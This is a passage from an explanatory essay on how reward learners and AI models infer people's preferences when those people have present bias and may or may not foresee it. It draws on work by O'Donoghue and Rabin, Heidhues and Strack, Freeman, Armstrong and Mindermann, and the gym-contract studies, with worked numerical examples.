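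With immediate rewards, the same assumption can lead the assistant to allow too much freedom. Suppose it is buying the cinema gift from the earlier example, where the four films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 and β is 1/2. It can buy an open coupon, or pay 6 more for a ticket valid only for the last film, for a net value of 13 − 6 = 7. If the assistant thinks the person is naive, it expects them to use the coupon on the third film, worth 8, so it buys the coupon. But a sophisticated person uses the coupon on the first film and gets 3, which is less than the 7 from the fixed ticket.

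The reverse mistake does less harm here. If the assistant mistakes a naive person for a sophisticated one, it predicts that an open coupon will bring only 3 and buys the fixed ticket. The person gets 7 when they could have had 8.

### Should the assistant warn a naive person?

An assistant could tell a naive person about their bias to try to make them sophisticated. Whether that helps depends on the task. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when someone has to do a single task with immediate costs, a sophisticated person always gets at least as much long-run reward as a naive person with the same β. A warning that made the person sophisticated would therefore never reduce their long-run reward on such a task. In the example of the report and the films, the warned person would miss the good film, worth 5, instead of the Johnny Depp film, worth 13.

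With the coupon, the same warning would do harm, because a naive person sees the film worth 8 and a sophisticated one sees the film worth 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin explain the difference by how foresight changes what you seem to lose by giving in today. You seem to lose more by putting off a job if you know you will procrastinate again tomorrow, but less by taking a treat now if you know you would otherwise take it too early next week.

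Foresight can help even when rewards are immediate. In their three-period example with a free reward at the end, the sophisticated person acts at once to avoid giving in next period, and gets a long-run reward of −1. A naive person with the same rewards gives in and gets −3, so a warning would help them here.

O'Donoghue and Rabin found no general rule for whether foresight helps a person who has several tasks to do, and in that case it can even make procrastination worse. They still suspect that it usually helps, including with addiction. A smoker who keeps planning to quit tomorrow would benefit from knowing that they won't. But someone convinced that they will eventually get addicted may decide they might as well start now.

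### How advice produces misleading evidence

The person's response to each recommendation gives the learner new data, which it interprets with the same wrong model. One round at the gym shows what can happen.

Suppose the assistant assumes that a naive person is sophisticated. It knows that the effort is 16 and β is 1/2, and its first guess for the fitness benefit *b* happens to be right, at 30. It offers the choice of an ordinary membership for 1 or a binding one for 3. The person takes the ordinary one and goes home. The assistant draws two conclusions:

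- As in the earlier gym example, the person must like owning a membership, since they knew they would go home.
- They turned down the binding membership, which would have cost 2 more and brought them the workout. From the desk, the workout must therefore be worth no more than 2, so ½(*b* − 16) is at most 2 and *b* is at most 20.

At first, only the assistant's forecast was wrong, but now its rewards are wrong too. If it settles on a benefit of 15, then by its estimate holding the person to a workout loses 1, on top of the extra 2 for the binding membership, so it stops offering that membership. It keeps suggesting ordinary memberships, which it thinks the person enjoys.

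The person accepts the next one, pays 1 and goes home, as the assistant now predicts. Nothing in later rounds contradicts its estimates. Meanwhile, the assistant has withdrawn the binding membership, which would have been worth 11 if offered alone.

When the assistant mistakes a sophisticated person for a naive one, it never makes the offer that would reveal the mistake. The person refuses ordinary memberships, which fits the inference that they care little about fitness. They would accept the binding membership, which would contradict the naive model, because under that model nobody pays extra to lose an option. But the assistant doesn't suggest it, because the person appears not to want to exercise.

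### Platforms that learn from engagement

Models of media platforms contain similar loops. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a platform that aims to make its users happy but can observe only how much they consume. They compare it to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would move the bowl.

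Their user also has a deliberate self and an impulsive self. After each item, the deliberate self still wants more with probability *q*. While it does, each item is worth *v* on average, and it always gives up *W*, the value of spending the time elsewhere. The impulsive self carries on to the next item with probability *p*, whatever the deliberate self wants. If the user visits, the expected length of the session and its utility to the deliberate self are

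$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that the deliberate self wanted and the second covers any items after that. Suppose *q* is 0.8, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, so the user wants five items on average. The table shows what happens as the content becomes harder to stop watching. The last column adds to the model a user who never expects the impulsive self to take over.

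| *p* | Items per visit | Utility per visit | Sophisticated user | Naive user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | Visits | Visits |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | Visits | Visits |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | Visits | Visits |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 | Stays away | Visits |

Small increases in *p* lengthen sessions but reduce what users get out of each visit. A platform that tests these increases takes the longer sessions as a sign that users are happier. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only *p* changes, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. Just above that level, the user quits "cold turkey". But if content that is harder to stop watching is also more enjoyable, engagement and utility can rise together for a while.

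The sudden exit depends on the user's self-awareness. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the deliberate self is sophisticated and can accurately estimate what a visit is worth. A naive user expects a utility of 5 from every visit, gets −4, and keeps coming back, so the platform never sees the exit that would have warned it of a problem.

Some other signals that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest have the same weakness. They propose watching whether fewer people visit while sessions get longer, and whether more users choose to add breaks to their feeds. Naive users would neither visit less nor add breaks. Breaks that the platform inserts would be more informative, because someone watching only on impulse may leave at the break whether or not they foresaw the problem.

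*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who try to steer an algorithm designed to maximise engagement. A user's deliberate self decides whether to open an item, and their impulsive self decides how long to stay. Suppose tempting items hold someone for ten minutes on average and the ones they value more hold them for four. To make the valuable items produce more engagement, the person has to open fewer than 40% of the tempting ones. They lose some enjoyment each time they refuse, so refusing is worthwhile only if they look far enough ahead. Shirali finds that they may have to look a long way ahead, but that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can shorten this horizon considerably.

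In Shirali's model, foresight means caring about later recommendations, and the deliberate self already accounts for the impulsive self's behaviour. A naive user might care just as much about later recommendations but see no need to refuse anything, because they expect to spend little time on tempting items.

None of these studies tests what happens when a recommender is wrong about how self-aware its users are, and a brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such test. Simpler measurements of harm also seem rare. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that only a few studies of recommenders examine what users lose by following the recommendations.

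### Can the assistant just ask?

Asking people what they want can help an assistant avoid these inferences, but the assistant has to be careful about what it asks and how it uses the answer.

If the assistant asks the two people at the gym desk whether they will exercise, the naive person says yes and the sophisticated person says no. The naive person is sincere but wrong, because the answer comes from the same false forecast that led them to join. If the assistant believes that answer, it will recommend the ordinary membership, which costs 1 and brings no benefit. The sophisticated person's forecast is correct, but the assistant would be wrong to treat it as a lack of interest in exercise.

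A better question is whether they would join and exercise if they could commit to both now. Both would say yes, because at the desk both value that plan at 6. Given the fee, the effort and β, the assistant can infer from a yes that −1 + ½(*b* − 16) is positive, so the benefit is above 18. If it has also seen the person skip a workout they were free to skip, it can infer that the benefit is below 32. The range from 18 to 32 contains the true value of 30, and neither limit depends on self-awareness. If the assistant uses the midpoint, 25, as its estimate, the binding membership looks worth 6, so it would recommend it.

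So a naive person's stated plan is poor evidence about what they will do but can be good evidence about what they value. However, the assistant has to ask in advance to get an answer that reflects long-run reward, because on the day of the workout both people would say that they would rather go home.

An assistant may forecast a person's behavior better by asking about their habits than about their current plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that people can know they are usually too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about their current one.

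Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with how much they do spend. In the example above, a user who wants five items and watches nine has watched four on impulse, which implies that *p* is 0.8. Users only have to say what they want, because the platform's records show what they do, so the method works for naive users too. But surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than observing users does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly to find out when engagement is a misleading measure.

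Letting users choose the kind of assistant they want is riskier. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) proposes a recommender that steers people towards enriching content and away from tempting content. It suggests offering new users a choice between this and a system that maximises engagement, and argues that they would always choose the first because it serves their goals at the time they choose. That holds if users know that they will give in to temptation. A naive user expects to pick the enriching items from either system, so they see no benefit in the one designed to protect them. They will choose the engagement-maximising system if it offers even slightly more to choose from.

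## Can a learner work out which kind of planner it is watching?

If a learner already knows a person's rewards, it can quickly tell whether they are naive or sophisticated. For example, among the noisy gym visitors from earlier, with hyperbolic weights and α = 1, a naive person joins on about 73% of visits to the desk and a sophisticated person on about 27%. Each decision to join therefore multiplies the odds that the person is naive by about 2.7, and each decision to walk away divides them by the same factor. Ten visits by a naive person will typically raise those odds by a factor of about 100.

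But a reward learner doesn't start with that knowledge. A sophisticated person who gains 1 from joining produces the same percentages as the naive person who loses 1 from it. If the learner considers both descriptions possible, no number of visits will provide evidence for one over the other.

### When the only evidence is when a job gets done

Heidhues and Strack's result on task timing, described earlier, is a very general version of this. If the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, any β and δ will fit the record under either full naivety or full sophistication. This holds even for an observer with infinitely many records, who would know the exact probability that the person finishes in each period.

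For example, someone might have three days to do a job. Each morning they find out how much effort it would take that day, which is low with probability 1/4, medium with probability 1/4 and high with probability 1/2. In the record, they do the job on day 1 a quarter of the time. If they don't, they do it on day 2 half the time, and otherwise on day 3.

| | No present bias | β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
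| Effort on a low, middling or high day | 0, 5 or 10 | 0, 2 or 10 |
| Day 2: weight on leaving the job to day 3 | 6.25 | ½ × 5.5 = 2.75 |
| Day 2: does the job if effort is | Low or middling | Low or middling |
| Day 1: weight on leaving the job to later | 4.375 | ½ × 3.25 = 1.625 |
| Day 1: does the job if effort is | Low | Low |

Both columns match the record. The person with β = 1/2 could be naive or sophisticated. A naive person expects to compare each day-2 effort with 5.5 instead of 2.75, but 2 is below both numbers and 10 is above both, so both types make the same forecast. A learner that sees only the completion dates therefore can't tell which of the three people it is watching. If it assumes no present bias, it may infer an effort of 5 for a day that actually takes 2.

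Heidhues and Strack explain the general result in a similar way. Whether someone acts today depends on their present bias, β, and on how much they hope to gain by waiting for a better day. The hoped-for gain depends on the distribution of benefits, which the observer can't see, so different values of β can fit the same behavior if paired with different distributions. Heidhues and Strack needed separate proofs for sophisticated and fully naive people. Neither proof covers partial naivety, although they doubt that this omission matters economically.

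Completion times can at least show that the model is wrong. Heidhues and Strack prove that, with an unchanging distribution, the chance of finishing for somebody who hasn't yet finished can't fall as the deadline approaches. This holds for every β, δ and β̂, so a falling chance would count against the model without favouring either kind of planner.

Even this test needs records of individuals. Suppose half of a group have a 90% chance of finishing on any given day and the other half have a 10% chance. Half of the group finish on the first day, but only 18% of those left finish on the second, because most of the quick people have already finished. The group's rate falls sharply although no individual's chance has changed.

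### Assuming the shape of the costs

Economists who estimate present bias from completion times usually get around the problem by assuming that costs follow a particular type of distribution. Heidhues and Strack show how much the answer can depend on which type they pick. In their example, a person with no present bias has five periods to do a task, and the net benefit is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The analyst knows the exact completion probabilities, the mean and standard deviation of the benefits, and that δ is 1. The only mistake is in the assumed shape of the distribution. These are the values of β that fit best, when the true value is 1:

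| Assumed distribution | β if assumed sophisticated | β if assumed naive |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.819 | 0.817 |
| Logistic | 0.761 | 0.757 |
| Extreme value | 0.570 | 0.561 |

The assumption about self-awareness changes the estimate by less than 0.01, while the assumed shape changes it by about 0.25. Of the six combinations, the one that assumes a normal distribution and a naive person fits best, so an analyst who went by fit would conclude that someone with no present bias is naive with a β of about 0.82. The fit is also so close that a realistic amount of data would not reveal the mistake.

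A rush at the deadline isn't good evidence of present bias either. Heidhues and Strack compare two people who have ten days to pay a parking fine before it goes up by $5. One has no present bias, and the other is sophisticated, has a β of 0.7 and faces costs with a different spread. Their chances of paying differ by less than 1% on every day, and each has just over a 50% chance of paying on the last day if they haven't paid by then. Heidhues and Strack also report that Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider independently found the same problem in real data on New York City parking tickets, where substantially different values of β can explain when people pay.

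### What complete knowledge of someone's choices leaves open

A learner might observe much more than the date a job gets done. But Skalse and Abate show in Theorem 6 that even the entire policy of a noisy sophisticated person determines only how much better each option looks than the others at each decision. Theorem 7 extends this to noisy naive people. Both theorems assume that the learner already knows the person's discount function, noise level and which kind of planner they are.

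Even with the right observation model and unlimited data, the learner may not be able to tell which plan to recommend. The noisy naive gym member has true rewards of −1 for joining, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit. From their behaviour, the learner can work out that exercising is worth −1 to them on the day and that joining is worth 1 at the desk. Rewards of 1 for joining, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefit would give the same two values. Under those rewards, the plan with the highest long-run reward is to join and go home, for a total of 1. Under the true rewards, the best plan is to join and exercise, for a total of 13.

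Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. Theorem 8 applies to any two discount functions that differ at some delay the task is long enough to reach. It shows that, for some tasks, a person's behaviour under one function does not reveal enough about their rewards to predict what they would do under the other. Theorem 9 extends this to nearly all tasks if the two functions give the next step different weights relative to the present. Both theorems also apply when the other function is exponential, so the learner may be unable to work out what the person would do without their present bias.

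These two theorems compare different discount functions, so neither applies to a comparison of naive and sophisticated planning under the same function.

In the gym example, a little outside knowledge can be enough to identify the planner. If the learner knows that the fee is worth −1 and going home is worth 0, it can rule out sophistication, which would require a positive reward for joining. It can also solve for the other two rewards under the naive model, which gives exactly −16 and 30.

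The same knowledge helps less if the person is sophisticated. Their choices at the desk reflect only the fee, because they expect to go home. Exercising is worth −1 on the day, which fits an effort of 16 and a benefit of 30, but also an effort of 1 and a benefit of 0, or an effort of 151 and a benefit of 300. The learner would also need to know the effort.

### Adding a date that nobody uses

Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, found a way to tell sophisticated people from naive ones without knowing their rewards. The method compares when the same person does a task given different sets of available dates. The person has to do the task exactly once and can't commit to a date in advance.

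Suppose a job takes effort worth 8 today, 12 tomorrow or 20 the day after, and β is 1/2. These numbers meet Freeman's conditions for such a test.

| Dates available | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|
| Today (8) or tomorrow (12) | Tomorrow | Tomorrow |
| Today (8) or the day after (20) | Today | Today |
| Tomorrow (12) or the day after (20) | The day after | The day after |
| All three | The day after | Today |

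When a task can be done on only two dates, there is no later choice to forecast, so both kinds of planner act the same way. Suppose the task takes 8 units of effort today, 12 tomorrow or 20 the day after, and both planners count future effort at half. Today, they would rather wait until tomorrow, because 12 feels like 6, but they would rather do the task now than wait until the day after, because 20 feels like 10. Tomorrow, they will want to wait again, because the 20 will still feel like 10, which is less than 12.

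When all three dates are available, the naive person expects to do the job tomorrow, because 12 is less than 20. They wait today, wait again tomorrow, and end up with the 20. The sophisticated person knows that they would wait again tomorrow, so they do the job today.

Comparing the last row with the rows above it shows that adding a date can change a person's choice even if they don't use that date. If today and the day after are available, adding tomorrow makes the naive person finish *later*. If today and tomorrow are available, adding the day after makes the sophisticated person finish *earlier*. Somebody without present bias would never change their choice because of a date they don't use.

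Freeman proves that adding an extra opportunity to do a task, which the person then doesn't use, never makes fully naive people do the task earlier and never makes sophisticated people do it later. The proof doesn't rely on the β-δ formula, so a learner can use these changes in timing as a test without first estimating how the person discounts. Freeman gives the example of a professor who moves a deadline from the start of the exam period to the end. A naive student may start the assignment later, expecting to use the extra time well. A more sophisticated student may realise that they would end up doing it just before an important exam, and finish it sooner than they would have with the original deadline.

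A learner that knows β and the costs can also use the test to measure partial naivety. With all three dates available, a person expects to do the job tomorrow if 12 is less than 20β̂, so they wait today if β̂ is above 0.6 and do the job today if it is below. If tomorrow's effort is 11, the threshold is 0.55. Someone with a β̂ of 0.58 will therefore do the 8-12-20 job today but leave the 8-11-20 job until the day after tomorrow. A learner that saw both choices could conclude that β̂ is between 0.55 and 0.6.

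This person would look sophisticated in one test and naive in the other. Freeman proves that, in the β-δ model and with a wide enough range of tasks, every partially naive person can be made to move in both directions. So one observed move rules out either full naivety or full sophistication, but it can't show that the person is at the opposite extreme.

A learner shouldn't use earliness as a measure of self-awareness either, because overestimating their future self-control can make someone finish before a sophisticated person would. In one of Freeman's examples, a job can be done on any of four dates, at costs of 40, 60, 70 and 100, and β = 0.65. A sophisticated person knows they would put the job off on the third date, when the final cost of 100 would feel like 65, less than the 70 for doing it then. They would therefore do it on the second date, because 60 is less than 65. On the first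 date, that future cost of 60 feels like 39, so they wait rather than do the job for 40. Someone with the same β but a β̂ of 0.8 expects to wait on the second date and wrongly expects to do the job on the third. On the first date, the third date's cost feels like 45.5, so they do the job immediately.

People who find resisting temptation unpleasant, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, can behave like sophisticated people with present bias. Freeman shows that for both groups, adding a date they don't use can make them finish earlier but never later. If a person finishes earlier when such a date is added, the learner can conclude that they aren't fully naive, but not that they expect to give in to temptation.

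The test also depends on how costs change over time. Heidhues and Strack prove that when each period's net benefit is a fresh draw from the same distribution, every self prefers a later deadline. An extension makes waiting more attractive, so it can't make even a sophisticated person more likely to do the task on the first day. Freeman's student finishes sooner only because the later days are predictably worse. On a task without such a pattern, a learner would be wrong to infer that a person is naive from seeing them slow down after an extension.

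A learner can sometimes identify the kind of planner from choices over one set of dates. Freeman shows that naive and partially naive people sometimes skip an early option for a later one that is worse in every respect. People who foresee at least some of their bias sometimes take an early option that is worse in every respect than a later one. O'Donoghue and Rabin's two three-period examples from earlier include both kinds of choice, with one person passing up a free reward and another acting too soon and ending up worse off. But the learner can recognise such choices only if it knows which outcomes are better, which is part of what it is trying to infer.

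Freeman points out that companies could use such tests too. A bank that sees when a customer pays their bills could learn how naive the customer is and offer them products that exploit that naivety.

### What someone will pay for

A learner that can make offers has another way to identify people who foresee their bias. Naive people won't pay for a commitment, as the cinema and gym examples showed. Heidhues and Strack describe a more surprising case, in which a sophisticated person will pay a tax that is the same whenever they act.

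The person has three chances to cash in a single reward. Each time, the payoff is 1.5 with probability 3/4 and 0.25 with probability 1/4. They are sophisticated, with an extreme β of 1/8. Without a tax, they always take the first payoff, because even 0.25 now beats an average future payoff of 1.19, which they value at only 0.15 now. A tax of 0.125 on cashing in reduces the low payoff to 0.125. Waiting then feels slightly better than taking the low payoff at either of the first two chances, so they turn it down both times. Even after tax, their average payoff rises from 1.19 to 1.36.

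A naive person expects to hold out for the high payoff anyway, so they see the tax as just a loss. Heidhues and Strack conclude that someone who will pay to make their own payoffs worse must foresee at least some present bias. Refusing to pay shows much less, because in many tasks a tax wouldn't help a sophisticated person either.

Refusing a deadline is weak evidence for a similar reason. A sophisticated person may want one when costs rise predictably, but not when the cost is drawn anew each period. In another example from Heidhues and Strack, a task costs 0.9 on the first day, 1 on the second and 1.5 on the third, and β is 1/2. The person would do the task on the second day if that were the last day, but if a third day is available, they wait until the third. On the first day, a deadline at the end of the second day would reduce the discounted cost they expect from 0.75 to 0.5, so they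 would give up as much as 0.25 to have it.

Heidhues and Strack also ask what an observer could learn from knowing, in every period, how much the person would pay to keep the task open. This helps to separate two reasons for waiting, because the value of waiting drops quickly as the days run out if the person is waiting for a better day, and more slowly if they are waiting because of present bias. For sophisticated people whose utility is linear in money, Heidhues and Strack derive exactly which values of β and δ remain possible.

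Even then, the learner needs a lot of data. In the earlier five-period example, these payments don't usefully narrow down β. With 20 periods they do, provided the learner knows δ is 1 and observes every payment and probability exactly. Heidhues and Strack say that numerical methods can extend the approach to partially naive people.

### Estimating present bias from long records

Most of the data a learner could get in practice come from people's everyday lives, where nobody offers them extra dates or taxes. Economists analyse such records with dynamic discrete choice models, which are closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. In each period, a person in a known situation chooses among a few actions, and the choice affects which situation comes next. The analyst doesn't see the random shocks that make the person choose differently in the same situation, but assumes they follow a known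 distribution.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that such records have the same basic problem as completion times. They consider sophisticated people and set the reward of one action to zero as a reference point. For every β and δ, exactly one set of rewards then reproduces the person's choice probabilities perfectly, so the analyst has no reason to prefer one β to another from the choices alone.

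The usual remedy is to find something that affects a person's future without affecting their reward today, which economists call an exclusion restriction. For example, two people may get the same reward from skipping a medical test today but have different chances of falling ill later. If they choose differently, it can only be because of how much weight they give the future. Fang and Wang (2015) used such restrictions to study women's decisions about mammograms in a model that allows for partial naivety, and offered a proof that the data could identify β, β̂ and δ.

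Abbring and Daljord later rebutted that proof. Abbring and colleagues summarise the rebuttal as showing that Fang and Wang's main claim has no implications for whether the data identify the model, and that the main proof is incorrect and incomplete. The proof therefore gives no support to estimates of β̂ from this method, though Abbring and colleagues think the model may well be identified after all.

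In a paper written in 2020 and posted in 2025, Abbring and colleagues use two exclusion restrictions to narrow the possibilities for a sophisticated person, usually to a finite number of pairs of β and δ. The simplest case has three periods. Choices in the second period show how much the person discounts the third, which gives the product βδ. Choices in the first period also depend on what the person expects to do in the second, which makes it possible to separate β from δ.

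In practice, β and δ are hard to separate because they play nearly interchangeable roles in the equations. The data can give a quite precise estimate of their product, but not of the two numbers individually. A β of 0.7 with a δ of 1 has almost the same product as a β of 0.74 with a δ of 0.95. Abbring and colleagues attribute the problem to exclusion restrictions not capturing preference reversals well, since reversals distinguish present bias from ordinary impatience. They suggest that a person's willingness to restrict their own future choices may be more informative.

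The method doesn't readily extend to naive or partially naive people, because the analyst has to know what the person expected to do next. A sophisticated person's expectations are correct, so the analyst can infer them from the person's recorded choices, but a naive person's expectations don't appear in the record. Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, gives this as a reason to assume sophistication from the start. Tsubota shows that under this assumption, and if rewards don't change over time, changes in a person's choices as the horizon approaches can determine β, δ and the rewards.

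So these methods mostly recover β by assuming how aware people are of their own present bias. According to Abbring and colleagues, an exception is Mahajan and colleagues (2019), who studied demand for insecticide-treated bed nets and showed that a three-period model can identify the preferences of partially naive people under particular exclusion restrictions.

Records of spending and saving may be especially unhelpful. Freeman cites a result by Blow and colleagues (2015) that spending and saving behaviour can't distinguish naive present bias from no present bias.

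### Inferring the type along with the rewards

In the mid-2010s, Evans and colleagues used a learner that infers a person's type together with their rewards and beliefs, as described earlier, rather than trying to prove which type the person is. This always gives an answer, but when two combinations predict the same behaviour, the starting probabilities determine the answer.

Evans and colleagues tested the learner on walks through a small grid of streets with a few restaurants. In one test, a person ended up at the doughnut shop on two walks out of three and at the vegetarian café on the other. Just counting visits would suggest a preference for doughnuts, but someone who prefers the café and gives in when they pass the doughnut shop could produce the same record. The learner estimated a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. When 50 people judged the same walks, 54% also thought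 the person preferred the café.

Both numbers are close to an even split, so neither the learner nor the people were confident. Still, both gave weight to temptation as an explanation, since they would otherwise have followed the majority of the visits. Their agreement doesn't show that they were right about the walker's actual preferences.

In the second experiment, false beliefs and plain preferences did better than time inconsistency as explanations of the walks. This is reasonable because a single walk provides little evidence. Someone who ends up at the doughnut shop may simply like doughnuts, and someone who takes a detour may not know about the shorter route. To explain the same walk by temptation, an observer has to suppose both that the person prefers the café and that they can't resist the doughnut. The people who explained Beth's detour by temptation had more evidence, because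 they had also seen earlier walks.

A more informative street layout would also help. Suppose the doughnut shop had another branch much closer to where the person starts. Someone who set out to buy a doughnut would go there. If the person instead walks past the turning for that branch, heads for the café and stops at the original shop on the way, liking doughnuts no longer fully explains the walk. The learner would have to suppose that the person didn't know about the closer branch, or that they gave in to a temptation they hadn't planned for. As in Freeman's test, an option that the person doesn't use shows what they were planning.

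### Learning the planner from scratch

Evans and colleagues gave their learner a short list of planner types. Without such a list, a learner can't work out how a person plans from the data unless it makes further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

We can describe a person by pairing a reward function with a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. Many pairs produce the same behaviour. The gym member who joins and goes home could be a naive planner who dislikes the fee or a sophisticated planner who enjoys owning a membership. They could also be a planner who always picks the worst option, with all of the naive planner's rewards and forecasts reversed. No amount of data on this person's behaviour can distinguish these pairs, because they all predict that behaviour equally well.

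Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner can't identify the right pair of planner and reward function by choosing the simplest one. One possible pair combines a reward function that gives 1 for doing whatever the person in fact does with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. We learn nothing from this pair about what the person wants, beyond what they did, but describing it takes little more than describing the behaviour. Any correct pair also has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler and may well be more complicated.

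This result applies to a learner that considers every possible planner. A learner that only has to choose between naive and sophisticated planning can sometimes do so with a known fee or an extra date. But its designers need some basis other than the person's behaviour for limiting the options to those two.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner by making an assumption that avoids the impossibility result. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans in grid worlds, then used it to infer rewards. In one version, the learner was given the true rewards for some tasks and used them to learn the person's biases. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to optimal and started from a network that planned well. The simulated people included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters.

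Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could lead to better inferences about rewards than assuming the wrong planner, but a neural network only approximates planning, and the errors from that approximation outweighed the benefit. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in what is known about human biases. That conclusion is about the networks of 2019, and better networks could reduce the approximation errors. The learner would still need known rewards or some similar assumption, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds however well the learner can imitate a person.

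*Irrationality can help reward inference* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2019) argues that a person's biases can make their behaviour more informative, if the learner models those biases correctly. In the café example, when someone without present bias takes the direct route, the learner can infer only that they prefer the café to the doughnut, so the café's value could be anything above 6. Beth's detour narrows the value to between 8 and 12, but only if the learner knows her β and that she is sophisticated.

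Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) have since extended inverse reinforcement learning to other forms of discounting. Skalse and Abate note that Schultheis and colleagues, like Evans and colleagues and Chan and colleagues before them, did not work out formally how far the behaviour of present-biased people determines their rewards. Skalse and Abate's theorems partly fill that gap.

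## How self-aware are people, as far as has been measured?

If a learner can't tell from someone's choices what kind of planner they are, it could use whichever assumption fits most people. Economists have measured self-awareness mainly by asking people to predict their own behaviour and comparing the predictions with what they did. In most of these studies, people foresaw only part of their present bias, and in some they foresaw almost none. So assuming that everyone is sophisticated would usually be less accurate than assuming that everyone is naive. There are exceptions, such as experienced payday borrowers.

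The calculations of what a learner would infer from each study are new.

### Predicting unpleasant work

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 participants over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks they would do at various wages. Participants made these choices both for immediate work and for work on later dates, and also predicted what they would choose when the later work became immediate.

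Because the pay always came later, β discounts effort and pay equally when the work is also in the future, but discounts only the pay when the work is immediate. A present-biased person therefore chooses to do less when the work is immediate. Their prediction of how much they will choose depends on β̂ instead. Suppose someone plans 100 tasks for next week but chooses only 89 when the day comes. A sophisticated person would have predicted 89, and a naive person 100.

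Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any later date, which gave an estimated β of 0.83. They predicted little of this difference. In one version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin estimate from individual data that participants understood 9–18% of their present bias. In the example, a person with that much self-awareness would predict 98 or 99 tasks.

A learner given only the work choices would infer the same rewards under either assumption, because each choice stands alone and involves no forecast. But if it were also given the predictions and assumed sophistication, it would treat the prediction of 98 as accurate and wrongly infer from the 89 that the person had come to dislike the work more in the meantime.

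Fedyk (2024) used a similar design and also asked participants about other people. Participants expected no present bias in themselves but estimated other people's β at 0.87, close to the true figure. A person's forecast of what others will do may therefore predict that person's own behaviour better than their forecast about themselves.

Cerrone and colleagues (2026) found more self-awareness in a three-day online experiment. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, and predicted that they would choose 10% fewer. Cerrone and colleagues also varied whether the pay was immediate, so they could estimate present bias separately for work and money. The table gives the ranges they report for all three experiments. The last column is the share of the bias that people foresaw, (1 − β̂)/(1 − β).

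| Experiment | β | β̂ | Share foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.81–0.84 | 1.00–1.01 | None |
| Fedyk | 0.82–0.86 | 1.03–1.05 | None |
| Cerrone and colleagues, work | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 | 57–67% |
| Cerrone and colleagues, money | 0.93–1.09 | 0.95–1.04 | No clear bias to foresee |

One likely reason for the difference is that participants in the newest experiment predicted their choices a day ahead, not a week ahead. The result is also uncertain, because the main analysis covers only 80 people and, with separate estimates for work and money, can't statistically rule out either full naivety or full sophistication about work.

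The estimate of self-awareness also depends on the model. The two earlier experiments assumed that β and β̂ were the same for work and money. When Cerrone and colleagues made that assumption with their own data, they got a β of 0.71 and a β̂ of 0.74, which would mean that people foresaw about 90% of their bias. That model fit the data significantly worse than the one with separate estimates for work and money.

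The values of β may be too high. Experiments of this kind usually carry out only one of a participant's many choices, drawn at random, so no single choice is certain to count. Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias when a choice's consequence was certain as well as immediate. If people's predictions don't account for this extra bias, they foresee a smaller share of their bias than the table suggests.

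### Paying for a gym

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is about gym contracts. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs through billing and attendance records. Those who chose an unsubsidised monthly contract, at over $70 a month, went 4.36 times a month on average in their first six months. They paid about $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. Four in five of them would have saved money with the pass.

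The clubs' members probably expected to go more often than they did. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 people in a Californian shopping mall about their gym visits, and on average they forecast 9.5 visits for the next month. The clubs' records show that members averaged 4.17 visits a month. When asked to imagine going only five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the pass. The survey was small and covered different people, so it supports this explanation of the members' behavior but doesn't prove it.

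A sophisticated person might overpay for a monthly contract because it makes each extra visit free, which encourages them to go. Sophistication doesn't explain as well why members took so long to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of their contract, at a cost of $187.

DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long sophisticated and naive people would delay cancelling a gym membership. They first assumed that the effort of cancelling varies from day to day and is equivalent to $10 or less on one day in five. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 who had stopped going and was paying $70 a month would then delay by at most 5.3 days on average. In another version, cancelling takes effort equivalent to about $15 and saves $1 a day. A sophisticated person would delay by less than 15 days even with a β of 0.5, but a naive person with a β of 0.7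 would delay by more than 60 days, as the members did.

We can reverse the first calculation to see what a learner that assumes sophistication would infer from a 60-day delay. It would have to reach one of these conclusions:

- Cancelling takes effort worth at least $112 on four days out of five, although a member can do it by sending a letter.
- β is at most about 0.07.
- The member gets at least $2.12 a day, or about $64 a month, from belonging to a gym they no longer visit.

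The third is the invented liking for memberships from the earlier gym example, now with a dollar value.

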